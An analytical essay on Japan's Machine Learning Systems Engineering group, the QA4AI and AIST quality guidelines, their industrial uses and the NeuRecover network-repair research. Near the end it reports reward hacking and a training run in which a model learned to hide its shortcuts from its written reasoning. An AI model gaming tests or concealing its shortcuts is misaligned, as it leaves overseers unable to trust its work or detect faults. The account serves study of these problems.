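# The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE) in Japan: its influence on industry and its limits from the viewpoint of AI alignment

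## What MLSE is and the problem it set out to solve

The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE, in Japanese 機械学習工学研究会) is a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST). Its members are researchers and company engineers who build products around machine learning, where software's behaviour comes from example data instead of rules a programmer wrote. They want established methods for specifying, building, testing and operating such products, like those ordinary software has had for decades. They call this discipline machine learning engineering.

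JSSST founded the group in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The founders had in mind models that predict, recommend or detect things inside a company's product. Since then, much larger general-purpose models have arrived, along with AI alignment, a sizeable research field that studies whether such models do what people want. No alignment researcher appears to have published an assessment of MLSE, so judging how much of its approach still holds has to start from the founders' aims.

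### A request for help

Hiroshi Maruyama, who had spent 26 years at IBM Research in Tokyo, became chief strategy officer of Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, in April 2016. In 2016 and 2017 he asked software engineers for help with the machine-learning systems that companies like his were starting to build. A panel at a 2017 symposium followed. In *Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (2022), a keynote that looked back on five years of the work, Maruyama dates the community's launch to 2017. The formal group came a few months later, and more than 500 people took part in its kick-off.

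Between the panel and the founding, four of the organisers ran a workshop session on the island of Miyajima and put their case most bluntly. In *機械学習工学* ("Machine Learning Engineering"), Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that traditional software engineering had had almost no effect on machine-learning systems and that engineers were relying on trial and error. They called for a new paradigm.

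A year later, Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) were more hopeful. In *編集にあたって* ("From the Editors"), they compared the situation to the software crisis of about half a century earlier, when programs ran over budget, came in late or never worked properly. Researchers responded to that crisis by developing methods for defining requirements, writing programs, managing projects and checking quality, and the two editors argued that engineers of machine-learning systems should be able to do the same. The comparison is encouraging but not a very strong argument, because much of what resolved the earlier crisis depended on people being able to read a program and say what each part was for, which they can't do with a trained model.

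### Written software and trained software

Fuyuki Ishikawa of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, who played a central part in launching MLSE, explained how machine learning differs from conventional software development in an interview for NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018). In conventional development, which is deductive, people decide what the system is for, write rules to suit, and program the rules. Machine learning is inductive. People supply a lot of data and a training procedure produces the behaviour, so the engineers cannot say for sure what the system can or cannot do until they try it.

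This causes business problems before it causes technical ones. A firm that writes tax software can discuss the system's value with its client, work out the cost and sign a contract. With machine learning, nobody knows how accurate the system will be until it is built. Companies therefore build a trial version first, but Ishikawa thought this had its own problems. Some firms put too much effort into the trial. The trial data may also not resemble the real data, so the client can later complain that a system that passed the trial is not accurate enough.

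The lack of a specification is also why people want the technology. In the same interview, Ishikawa said the most amazing thing about machine learning is that a system can do vaguely defined things that nobody can put into words. For testers this is a problem, because they have little to test against if nobody can say what counts as correct.

A short exchange in Maruyama's keynote illustrates the practical difficulty. A software engineer asks a machine-learning engineer for a regression test, which checks for cases that an earlier version of a system handled correctly and a later version gets wrong. This request is routine for ordinary software. The engineer keeps a set of inputs with known right answers, reruns them all after every change, and treats any new failure as a fault to fix before release.

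A trained model does not fit this routine. *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly Reliable Machine Learning Systems"; Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which extra training data raised a model's overall accuracy from 78% to 82%, but a breakdown by attribute, such as red cars, showed that its weak areas had shifted and grown. Errors fell from 22 to 18 per 100 test images. The extra training could have fixed four errors and introduced none, or fixed all 22 and introduced 18 new ones. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second a driver could encounter a failure that the earlier model did not have.

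Engineers at Google used the name CACE ("Changing Anything Changes Everything") for the underlying property that a small change to a model or its data can alter the model's behaviour anywhere. In a well-organised program, a change to the invoice module does not affect the login module, so engineers can check the modules separately. But a neural network uses the same numerical weights to handle many different inputs, so retraining it to fix errors on one kind of image also changes weights it uses for other kinds.

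For a related reason, engineers often cannot find the cause of a fault from the output alone. Shin Nakajima, also of the National Institute of Informatics, pointed out in the same issue of NII Today that a correct learning algorithm may give strange results when given odd data, while a faulty one may give results that look right.

Ishikawa wanted to keep the old methods and combine the two kinds of software, with hand-written rules controlling the most critical parts. He also wanted clients and the public to accept that a learned component will sometimes be wrong, so that they would not overreact to the first accident. This position is more moderate than the one he and his colleagues had signed in January, and most of MLSE's later work is closer to it.

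All of this aims at reliability, the degree to which a system keeps doing what it is required to do under stated conditions. For example, a sign detector that must recognise stop signs in fog at a given rate is reliable if it meets that rate in fog, month after month. To apply this definition, someone must first write down the requirement and describe the conditions.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The standard worry is that training may reward a different goal from the one people had. If developers want an assistant to be correct but train it on human ratings, for example, it may learn to please the raters instead.

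### The 2018 questionnaire

One of the group's first acts was to survey practitioners about their difficulties. The online survey ran in June and July 2018 and received 278 valid answers. According to Ishikawa and colleagues, the organisers announced it to the MLSE community, software engineering research groups and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, as well as on mailing lists for data scientists and on social media. Of the respondents, 31% worked in manufacturing, 23% in software firms and 23% in information-processing services. By job, 34% worked in research and development, 26% in software development and only 2% in quality control or assurance.

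The central question went through eight activities: making decisions with the customer, handling training data, designing the architecture, testing and quality assurance, operation, debugging, updating, and project management. For each, respondents chose among these answers:

- existing ways of thinking will mostly stop working, and fundamentally different ones are needed;
- existing thinking applies, but the methods and tools are immature, which is a matter of time;
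- specialised methods and tools are already usable to some extent;
- the usual methods and tools will do;
- don't know.

Ishikawa and Yoshioka analysed the answers in a 2019 paper and found the largest gap from conventional practice in requirements (the decisions made with the customer) and in testing. Ishikawa reported in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* ("Testing and Verifying Machine Learning Systems") that 40% of respondents chose the most drastic answer on testing and quality assurance.

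The way the survey was run probably pushed the 40% figure up. The organisers recruited partly from a community that had formed around the belief that the old methods were failing, and the drastic answer closely matched what the founders had said in January. The form also allowed a "fundamentally different" idea to be one that somebody had already proposed but that had not become mainstream. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Even in this sympathetic sample, 60% gave some other answer, so most respondents did not go as far as the founders, who had claimed that existing software engineering had achieved next to nothing.

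The ranking of activities is more reliable than the percentage, because whatever inflated the answers on testing presumably inflated those on operation and debugging too. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* also supports the ranking. Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people and surveyed 342 more in 26 countries, and they too found that requirements and testing differed significantly from ordinary development, as did design and process. The questionnaire from summer 2018 recorded what engineers found difficult, but it cannot show how often machine-learning products failed or whether any new method would have helped. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) were still asking similar questions years later in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, an international survey of practitioners intended to steer research towards practical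 problems.

The organisers also asked which qualities had mattered in respondents' projects so far and which would matter in future ones. This question gets less attention but may be more revealing.

| Quality | Important so far (%) | Important in future (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing, explainable output | 71.0 | 64.7 |
| Coping with varied input | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Appealing, interesting or varied output | 29.0 | 32.0 |
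| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 16.3 | 26.4 |
| Security | 11.4 | 23.0 |
| Privacy | 10.2 | 17.5 |

About one respondent in six had worked on projects where safety mattered, so most were evidently not building systems like self-driving cars. They had to persuade a customer or a manager to accept an output that nobody could explain, and they expected maintenance to become a much bigger problem.

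In February 2019 the researchers followed up by interviewing four companies, two that developed machine-learning systems and two that commissioned and used them. Each company judged the quality of its data and models in its own way, and the interviews pointed to a need for general standards. Companies were also unsure what to write down for whoever would maintain the system next. For conventional systems they keep design documents and test records in a set form, but nobody had settled on an equivalent for trained models.

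### What the group does

MLSE is mostly a place to meet. Ishikawa said at the start that the organisers would act as facilitators and that he expected most participants to be company engineers and researchers. Masashi Sugiyama, who then directed the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a national AI research centre of some 650 people, went to an early meeting and was struck by the enthusiasm. He admitted that his own centre had few software engineering researchers. In December 2018 the organisers held iMLSE's *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (2018) in Nara, alongside a regional software engineering conference.

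MLSE's main event each year is its summer camp. For the 2022 camp, the organisers added a scheme called Early Birds (Kobayashi and Imai, 2022). Researchers sent in unfinished papers, and mentors from machine learning, software engineering, programming languages and computer systems commented on them. The mentors' only job was to help researchers get a paper into an international conference later, and they did not accept, reject or publish any papers themselves. Speakers could also present an idea for 15 minutes and then get up to 30 minutes of advice from the audience.

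MLSE members have also written a textbook, a guideline on the security of machine-learning systems and, jointly with other groups, a 2019 statement on fairness. The quality guidelines best known in Japanese industry come from two other bodies, the QA4AI consortium and the national research institute AIST. The division is less clear in practice. In 2019, Ishikawa and colleagues listed both MLSE and the QA4AI consortium among the community activities of their research programme. That overlap makes it hard to say which body deserves the credit for a given idea.

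Working groups do much of the detailed work. *MLSE WG開設申請書* ("Application to Open an MLSE Working Group"), a form filled in by Maruyama (2024), sets out their rules. A group must have a goal it can plausibly reach within three years. The steering committee reviews each group every year at the summer camp and can close it. A group gets no money in its first financial year and may not promote anyone's products.

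Maruyama proposed studying search problems whose goals and constraints change during the search, borrowing ideas from law, ecology and control theory. His premise was that language models basically imitate the past and cannot explore for new knowledge, which was easier to defend in October 2024 than it is now. The group started in December 2024, discussed its plans at a winter camp, interviewed specialists in fields such as materials research, and proposed a session for the 2025 summer camp. The programme has therefore followed its members' interests into the era of large language models, though this project is about discovery rather than quality assurance.

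JSSST's *各研究会の紹介* ("Introducing the Groups") lists Takeo Imai of the company Idein as MLSE's present chair. Imai was one of the four organisers of the Miyajima session, so a founder still runs the group.

In the December 2022 keynote, Maruyama sorted the group's original goals into those it had achieved and those it had not. He counted a shortage of success stories from industry among the disappointments. The admission deserves some weight, because a founder speaking to fellow software engineers had good reason to share such stories if he had them. Few companies may have succeeded with these methods, or companies may have succeeded and kept quiet, as manufacturers often do about how they test their products. In either case, the turnout of 500 people at the kick-off is evidence that engineers wanted help, but only the companies can show whether they got it.

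## Quality guidelines and their use in Japanese factories and car companies

The clearest published evidence from companies concerns two guidelines that MLSE did not write. The QA4AI consortium, whose members come from companies, universities and research institutes, started in the same month as MLSE and released its guideline in May 2019. AIST released the other, the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline (AIQM), in June 2020. Neither is legally required.

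### How the guidelines work

Matsu's *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (2022) introduces the five axes of QA4AI, each of which has a checklist for the development team. Data integrity covers the data for training and testing, and model robustness covers the trained model. System quality covers the whole product around the model. Process agility covers how quickly the team can test, release and correct the product. Customer expectation covers what the customer hopes for and whether they accept that the product will sometimes be wrong.

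Further chapters apply the axes to content generators, smart speakers, industrial processes, self-driving cars and software that reads text in images. The consortium added large language models in 2024, according to *AIリスク対策技術* (2026) ("Technologies Against AI Risk"), a review by the Japan Science and Technology Agency's research-strategy centre. The business-software company SmartHR linked to the April 2025 edition in *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a September talk on testing products that contain language models.

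AIQM works from the top down. A company first decides what the whole product must achieve for its user, which AIST calls quality in use. From that it works out what the learned component must deliver to the rest of the product (external quality), and then which properties of the data, model and program will produce that result (internal quality). AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), the fourth edition, gives a self-driving car as an example. The car must not hit obstacles, so its object recogniser has to work in all the weather conditions and at all the times of day the designers expect. Engineers therefore have to check that the training data cover those situations.

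The fourth edition lists five external qualities (risk avoidance, performance, fairness, privacy and security) and 14 internal ones. For every external quality except security the company picks a level, and a higher level means more work for the engineers. The level for risk depends on how bad a mistake could be and whether a person could prevent the harm. Some of AIST's levels are:

| Worst expected harm | Nobody can step in | Someone monitors and can step in | Someone must always confirm or operate by hand |
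|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | Existing safety standards first | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Definite financial damage | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slight loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For most of the internal qualities, a risk level of 0.1 calls for at least Level 1 work, a risk level of 0.2 for at least Level 2, and a risk level of 1 for Level 3. When engineers analyse the problem at Level 1, for instance, they record the main causes of poor quality and design the data based on them. At Level 3 they also study similar earlier systems and run a formal analysis such as a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

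AIST has not yet written the extra requirements for risk levels 2 to 4. At levels 3 and 4, it tells companies to rethink the design of the whole system, and where a mistake could kill someone, they must start from existing safety standards such as IEC 61508. AIQM therefore gives the least guidance for the systems that could do the most harm, though companies learn this before they build anything.

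AIQM also assumes that someone can label the right answers for at least part of the test data. AIST excludes problems where the builders cannot supply the right answer, such as a game-playing AI that is stronger than they are. The exclusion is reasonable for a factory, but it leaves out a central problem for alignment researchers, which is how people can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are.

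AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第6期のご案内* (2025), a prospectus for its training courses, still listed the fourth edition as the newest in September 2025, although SmartHR's talk links to revision 4.2.0. AIST covers generative AI in a separate guideline.

### An inspection camera that finds nothing

A hypothetical example shows what the guidelines are for. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, 10 of them defective, and uses a camera model to find the defective ones. If training goes wrong and the model passes every part, it finds no defects but still has an accuracy of 99.9%, because it is right about the other 9,990 parts.

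A second model catches 9 of the 10 defects and wrongly rejects 50 good parts. It makes 51 mistakes a day, so its accuracy is 99.49%. A manager who compares the two on accuracy alone will buy the first model, which is useless. The difference is clear from their recall, the share of defective parts a model catches, which is 0% for the first model and 90% for the second.

A company that followed AIQM would have several chances to notice that its model caught none of the ten defective parts. It has to list the features of the situation that matter, and these would clearly include whether a part is defective, because that changes the correct answer. It then has to treat each main risk as a separate case and check that the training and test data contain enough examples of each. Before testing, it must also write down how many mistakes it will accept, and it can set different limits for missed defects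 and false alarms. The failure is hard to overlook once the results for defective parts are listed separately.

Ten defects are still too few for a good test. A model that misses one defect in four would catch all ten about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power), so a perfect score could be luck. The factory would have to collect defects for ten days to test on 100.

AIST gives a more extreme example, in which an event happens once in a million times and the model needs 100 examples of it. A data set in natural proportions would need 100 million entries. Engineers may therefore include more rare cases than occur in reality, but AIST warns that this can make the model worse at common ones. Tokyo, for example, has snow on only one or two days a year. A model that reads traffic lights there still needs plenty of snowy images, but a model that forecasts a shop's sales may become less accurate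 if engineers give those days extra weight.

Under QA4AI, the same fault should come up on at least two axes. A reviewer checking data integrity would ask whether the test data include enough defective parts, and one checking model robustness would ask whether accuracy is the right measure. Discussing customer expectation could also show what a missed defect costs the factory. QA4AI depends more on the reviewer than AIQM does, because someone who fills in the checklist poorly can miss the fault.

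Neither guideline sets a minimum score that a factory's system must reach. A company could still write "99.9% accuracy" into its contract, and AIST lists accuracy among the measures a contract might use. AIQM assigns projects that are only trials to performance level 0, where the performance requirements do not apply.

According to the Japan Deep Learning Association (2021), both guidelines deal with the quality that reaches the final user, but a startup selling a model to a factory also needs to know what it can promise in the contract. The association wrote a handbook to help startups decide this, and the first product it discusses is defect inspection. AIST lists contracts among AIQM's uses, but the association evidently thought startups needed more help.

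### Oil and chemical plants

The best-documented use of either guideline is in oil and chemical plants. The economy ministry, the health and labour ministry and the fire agency published a guideline on AI for plant safety in November 2020 and revised it the following March. Many plants are ageing and short of safety staff, so AI that spots trouble early could help, but owners did not trust it. According to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), one owner said that they could leave only non-critical equipment to AI and that such equipment might not need inspecting anyway.

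The council took over the structure of AIQM's first edition, with its three layers of quality and its levels, and dropped fairness. It also added points from QA4AI's chapter on industrial processes. Companies then tried the method on seven systems, which the council describes in *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021) ("Summary of Seven Practical Examples"):

| Task | Companies |
|---|---|
| Predicting the thickness of pipe walls | Yokogawa Electric |
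| Diagnosing pipes from images | Mitsubishi Chemical with NEC |
| Diagnosing worn equipment | Yokogawa Electric |
| Detecting early signs of abnormality | Chiyoda with Seibu Oil; JGC |
| Optimising operation | ENEOS with Preferred Networks; Yokogawa Electric with JSR |

Yokogawa's pipe model uses process data to estimate how much metal a pipe has lost. A maintenance worker looks at the estimate and the sensor readings, then decides whether to measure the pipe. The worker can therefore catch a mistake by the model before it causes an accident, and this kind of human check lowers the risk level under AIQM.

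The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* confirms that these cases are based on actual assessments under the guideline. The published summaries cover each system's design and the quality levels the companies set. They show that companies could apply the method, but not whether it prevented any failures.

The council's example of abnormality detection also shows how hard the method is to apply. The model has to warn operators of trouble from 20 minutes to a few days ahead, and the council provisionally sets the risk level at 0.1 and the performance level at 1. At those levels, engineers must sample normal operation thoroughly but need not cover abnormal operation in the data. This is sensible, since plants rarely break down and operators will not cause breakdowns to collect training data. However, the council also wants as few missed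 abnormalities as possible, and engineers can hardly measure that without examples of abnormalities, which are even scarcer than the defects available for testing the inspection camera.

The health and labour ministry reported in *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂* ("Revision of the Plant-Safety Guideline") that use of the guideline had grown since November 2020, but its summary gave no figures. The fire agency sent the revision to prefectures as advice, so companies did not have to follow it. The approach has at least spread to nuclear power. In *原子力分野のAI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発* ("Development of a Basic Approach to AI Quality in the Nuclear Field"), Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, some of them from the reactor maker Hitachi-GE, base a draft for that industry on the plant guideline.

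### Car companies

Among Japanese companies, JST singles out the car-parts maker DENSO for its work on quality assurance for AI, including AI for self-driving. DENSO's Hiroshi Kuwajima and MLSE's Fuyuki Ishikawa wrote one of the early papers on the subject, *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019). They asked how SQuaRE, the international family of standards for software quality, would have to change for systems whose behaviour comes from training. They also wanted it to take account of newer demands such as fairness and explainability.

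The paper shows that DENSO, a large supplier, worked with an MLSE founder, but it does not show that DENSO used either guideline on a product. It came out less than three months after QA4AI's first edition and almost a year before AIQM's, so DENSO was working on the problem before AIST published its guideline.

Car companies also have international safety standards to follow. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. Engineers who follow it search for situations that are unknown or dangerous, test them, and change the system until those situations are known and safe. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components and their data, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems as a whole.

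JST traces much of this work to Europe and to international industry groups. Germany ran a project on testing automated driving from 2016 to 2019. In June 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published a white paper on safe automated driving that also discussed how to develop image recognition. ISO turned most of it into a technical report in 2020, and that report led to ISO/TS 5083. None of the eleven companies was Japanese. Japan had its own government programme on automated driving, but JST does not describe any role for MLSE, QA4AI or AIQM in its history of these standards.

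### Using a guideline and sitting on its committee

Many more manufacturers have employees on the guideline committees than appear in published accounts of use. Takahiro Toku, a manager at Mitsubishi Electric, lists a post on QA4AI's steering committee in *QA for the Better* (2025). He co-wrote a paper on the guideline in 2020 and joined the company only in 2024, so his membership is better evidence of his own involvement than of his employer's. According to *AIセーフティ・AIマネジメントを取り巻く国際標準と世界情勢* (2025), its author, Miyake, is a Sumitomo Electric engineer on secondment to AIST, where he works on AI security for AIQM. AIST states in AIQM's preface that committee members gave their views as individual engineers and did not speak for their companies.

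Outside the plant cases, it is hard to find a named manufacturer that has published an account of using either guideline on a product. SmartHR lists both as references, but it makes software, and a reference is weaker evidence than a completed assessment. AIST scheduled three courses for 2025, each with four sessions in Tokyo, which suggests there is demand. In March 2026 the AI Quality Management Initiative published *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026), a guide to help companies agree on the quality of AI they buy from one another. None of the bodies involved seems to have published a survey of how widely companies use this guidance.

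JST's assessments are the nearest substitute. In *AIソフトウェア工学* (2023) ("AI Software Engineering"), JST's research-strategy centre left open whether the two guidelines were good enough for development teams, outside certifiers or winning public acceptance. It also found that nobody had properly established whether the practical benefits of the new testing methods justified their cost. Three years later, JST judged that industrial practice was advancing, although machine learning engineering was not yet an established discipline after nearly a decade of work.

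The change in tone is encouraging, but less new evidence supports it than one might expect. Both JST reviews contain the same sentence about the guidelines leading to practice in industry and the same remark about DENSO. Third-party certification has progressed since 2023, but the services that large certifiers were starting to offer by 2026 used ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, rather than either Japanese guideline.

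### How much credit MLSE deserves

MLSE is linked to this work mostly through individuals. *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the English paper on QA4AI, has eleven authors, with Ishikawa listed first. He wrote about the guideline again with Ogawa and Nishi in *QA4AI Guideline for Quality Assurance of AI Systems* (2022). AIST compiled AIQM with the National Institute of Informatics, where Ishikawa works. Preferred Networks, which Maruyama had joined, took part in one of the plant cases.

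These links make some influence likely, but they do not show that the ideas came from MLSE. QA4AI is as old as MLSE and published its guideline 13 months after it was founded. Ishikawa was an expert on testing machine learning, so the consortium would have had good reason to want him even without MLSE. When Maruyama complained in December 2022 about the shortage of industrial success stories, the seven plant cases had been public for 21 months. Perhaps he thought seven were too few, or did not credit them to MLSE.

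AIQM has also had some influence abroad. According to JST, it contributed to the work of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, where Japan leads 17 of 67 projects. AIST and NEDO, the government agency that funded the guideline, deserve most of the credit for that.

The guideline on the security of machine-learning systems is more clearly MLSE's own work. In 2023 JST named it and AIQM as leading examples of guidance on analysing and countering attacks, such as tampering with training data or altering an image so that a model misclassifies it.

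## Repairing a driving model and correcting a frontier model

The Engineerable AI project is the clearest technical example of MLSE's approach. Fuyuki Ishikawa led it from January 2021 to March 2025, with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The researchers wanted to correct a chosen kind of mistake in a trained network without making it worse at what it already did well. MLSE did not run the project, but Ishikawa listed the group among his activities when he presented the work in December 2023.

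### Requirements finer than an average

In that talk, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術* ("Engineerable AI Techniques for Tailoring Trustworthy AI to Requirements"), Ishikawa (2023) argued that an average accuracy such as "at least 85% correct" does not make a system safe or trustworthy. A hospital may need a model to catch one rare form of a disease. A car company may want to reduce several dangerous kinds of mistakes and care much less about other kinds.

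A risk table lets engineers work on this. *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* ("AI Repair for the Safety of Automated Driving"), by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka, gives a sample row in which the network misclassifies a pedestrian in front of the car as a motorcycle rider. Other columns list the hazard, its risk level, the network's test result and whether that result is acceptable.

Retraining does not work well with such a table, because average accuracy can rise even as new failures appear. On 10,000 test images, a rise from 95% to 96% accuracy cuts the errors from 500 to 400, but all 400 could be images that the old network got right. Engineers who had checked each of the 500 old failures for danger would then have to check the 400 new ones.

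### How NeuRecover works

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, proposed a way to keep the number of new failures small. Six of the seven authors worked at Fujitsu and the seventh was Ishikawa. Applied to the pedestrian example, their method would run as follows:

1. Engineers choose the error, here pedestrians taken for riders, and collect examples from a "repair set" of images that they kept out of training.
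2. They compare two saved versions of the network, one from the end of training and one from a full pass through the training data earlier. Some images have regressed (right before, wrong now) and others have improved.
3. They look for the weights responsible. A suspect weight changed a lot between the two versions and strongly affects the regressed images. If it also strongly affects the improved images, they leave it alone.
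4. A search program tries new values for the suspect weights only. It starts with 200 candidate settings and moves them, over up to 100 rounds, towards the best settings found so far. A candidate scores well if it corrects wrong images and leaves right ones right.
5. Engineers test the result on fresh images. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that became right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that became wrong.

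The reasoning behind the second step is that if the network once got an image right, a small change should be enough to bring the right answer back. For the third step, Tokui and colleagues measured a weight's effect in two ways. The backward impact is how fast the error changes as the weight changes, and the forward impact is the size of the signal that passes through the weight. They ranked the weights on each measure and kept the top of each list:

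*W* = (*B*<sub>reg</sub> ∩ *F*<sub>reg</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>diff</sub>) \ (*B*<sub>imp</sub> ∩ *F*<sub>imp</sub>)

*B* and *F* are the weights with the largest backward and forward impact on regressed or improved images, and *W*<sub>diff</sub> contains the weights that changed most. The backslash means "except".

The fourth step can also be made more cautious. When the team repaired one specific error, they gave five times as much weight to keeping right answers as to correcting wrong ones. They also checked candidate repairs against the answers that the network had barely got right, since those are the most likely to become wrong.

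### What it fixed and what it broke

Tokui and colleagues trained three networks on each of three public image collections, which show traffic signs (GTSRB), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST), but not pedestrians. They compared NeuRecover with ordinary retraining and with Arachne, an earlier repair method that chooses which weights to change using only the images the network gets wrong.

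When any repair counted, retraining won. It raised accuracy in all nine combinations after ten passes through the data, while NeuRecover lowered it in seven. The authors suspected that retraining does well here because it can fix whichever errors are easiest. They therefore set a narrower task, to repair cats taken for dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts taken for T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. Each cell below gives the repair rate for the target label, followed by the break rate over all images:

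| Images and network | NeuRecover (%) | Arachne (%) | Retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 8-layer | 12.4 / 1.8 | 37.6 / 6.5 | 35.9 / 12.7 |
| Cats, VGG16 | 4.6 / 0.5 | 33.2 / 3.7 | 17.3 / 4.9 |
| Cats, VGG19 | 5.9 / 2.0 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 9.4 / 8.5 |
| Shirts, 8-layer | 8.2 / 0.5 | 19.1 / 2.9 | 22.5 / 3.1 |
| Shirts, VGG16 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 15.3 / 2.8 |
| Shirts, VGG19 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 70.3 / 15.7 | 9.2 / 2.3 |

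NeuRecover broke between a twelfth and a quarter as many images as retraining did, but it also repaired far fewer. In the second row, the VGG16 network initially classified 8,088 of 10,000 test images correctly and about 339 cats incorrectly. Retraining corrected about 59 of those cats and broke about 400 other images, while NeuRecover corrected about 16 cats and broke about 40 images. Overall accuracy rose in both cases, but it rose more with retraining.

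Whether correcting 16 cat images justifies 40 new failures depends on what the failures are. Tokui and colleagues call their method conservative and recommend it where each new failure requires an expensive safety check. They held an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies, who all agreed that repairing specific errors matters. Some mentioned networks misclassifying stop signs, or classifying other signs as "go ahead".

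The evidence is weaker than those examples suggest. The researchers left traffic signs, the collection closest to driving, out of the narrower task because it had too few images of each type of error. They had also stopped training early, and one of their networks read only 54% of the signs correctly. A fully trained network makes fewer mistakes, and those are probably harder to repair.

### From single errors to a list of risks

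A car company's risk table lists many risks, and fixing one may undo the fix for another. The National Institute of Informatics' *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception* (2023), a March press release issued with Kyushu University and JST, describes a different method for this problem, called distributed repair. The researchers search separately for the weights behind each error, such as mistaking a person for a rider or a train for a bus, and find a fix for that error. They then merge the fixes according to how dangerous each error is.

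A working group that included car companies had drawn up a prototype benchmark of 12 errors at three risk levels, combined into one risk score. On this benchmark, the team showed that it could repair several types of error together, which earlier methods had struggled to do. The release gives no scores. The Kyushu researchers behind the release worked on two other methods. One changes the network's structure, and the other takes visual features from images the model failed on, such as an unfamiliar kind of noise, and applies them to the training data.

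According to a poster by the National Institute of Informatics (2023), faults can also "shift" to different weights as a repair changes the network. The poster's method therefore searches for the responsible weights repeatedly during the repair, and it did better than the version that searched only once.

Fujitsu ran the trial closest to real use. In autumn 2022, its engineers tested regression-controlled repair on an AI application for public security, and the institute reported that the repair worked. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes what companies that need high reliability require from such updates, above all as few regressions as possible.

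In the project's final report, Ishikawa and colleagues used a larger benchmark, with 16 measures of different misclassifications in driving scenes. They improved more than half of these measures while keeping within the required limits. For two major cancers, the medical side of the project cut by more than 50% the number of rare, atypical lesions that conventional AI missed. JST graded the project A, "excellent".

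Neither result is a product in use on the road. An earlier review, JST's *探索加速型 第 2 次ステージゲート評価結果について* ("Results of the Second Stage-Gate Evaluation"), recorded a plan to build the methods into a development tool and have hospitals and companies try it. The final report describes proofs of concept and names no company that adopted the tool. Car makers helped write the tests, which is more industrial involvement than most academic projects get, but it is unknown whether any of them repaired a production network this way.

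Ishikawa has since helped to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repaired a vision transformer on 18 sets of errors and corrected an average of 74.7% of the errors, against 17.1% for Arachne. Each set had only 8 to 42 test images, so a single image could change a result by up to 12.5 percentage points. The network only classified images, and the team did not try the method on a language model.

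### Four premises, applied to frontier models

In January 2025, Ishikawa gave a talk on this work with the English title *AI Performance Alignment*. He used "alignment" to mean adjusting a network's errors to fit a list of safety requirements. Alignment researchers work on a broader problem, and they mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Japanese approach to repair works if engineers can identify the fault, the tests resemble real use, the model does not behave differently because it is being tested, and a fix does not change the model's behavior elsewhere.

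**Naming the fault.** In the driving benchmark, the fault is directly visible. The network labels a pedestrian as a "rider", and anyone can count how often that happens. Developers of a frontier model can often name a fault but have to infer its presence from indirect signs. In reward hacking, for example, a model in training earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job.

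Google encountered the difficulty in one of its own training runs, when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to the company's longer safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

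An engineer who counted only the shortcuts that the model openly discussed would have concluded that the repair had worked very well. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model openly discussed shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The count of misread pedestrians can't become misleading in this way, because the engineers have the right answers and the driving network has no separate account of itself to change.

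Tokui and colleagues measured repairs and breaks on images from the same collections they had used for training and repair. *DeepRepair (2020)*, the paper behind the Kyushu method for unfamiliar noise, states that a network works best when its training data are close to the data it will process in use. Engineers can get reasonably near to this for a car camera by listing kinds of weather, light and road user, then adding failures from the road as they occur. No such list exists for a frontier model, because people use the same model to translate letters, write software and run errands on the web, and they keep finding new uses after its release. A break rate of 0.5% on 10,000 prompts would cover only the uses the testers had thought of.

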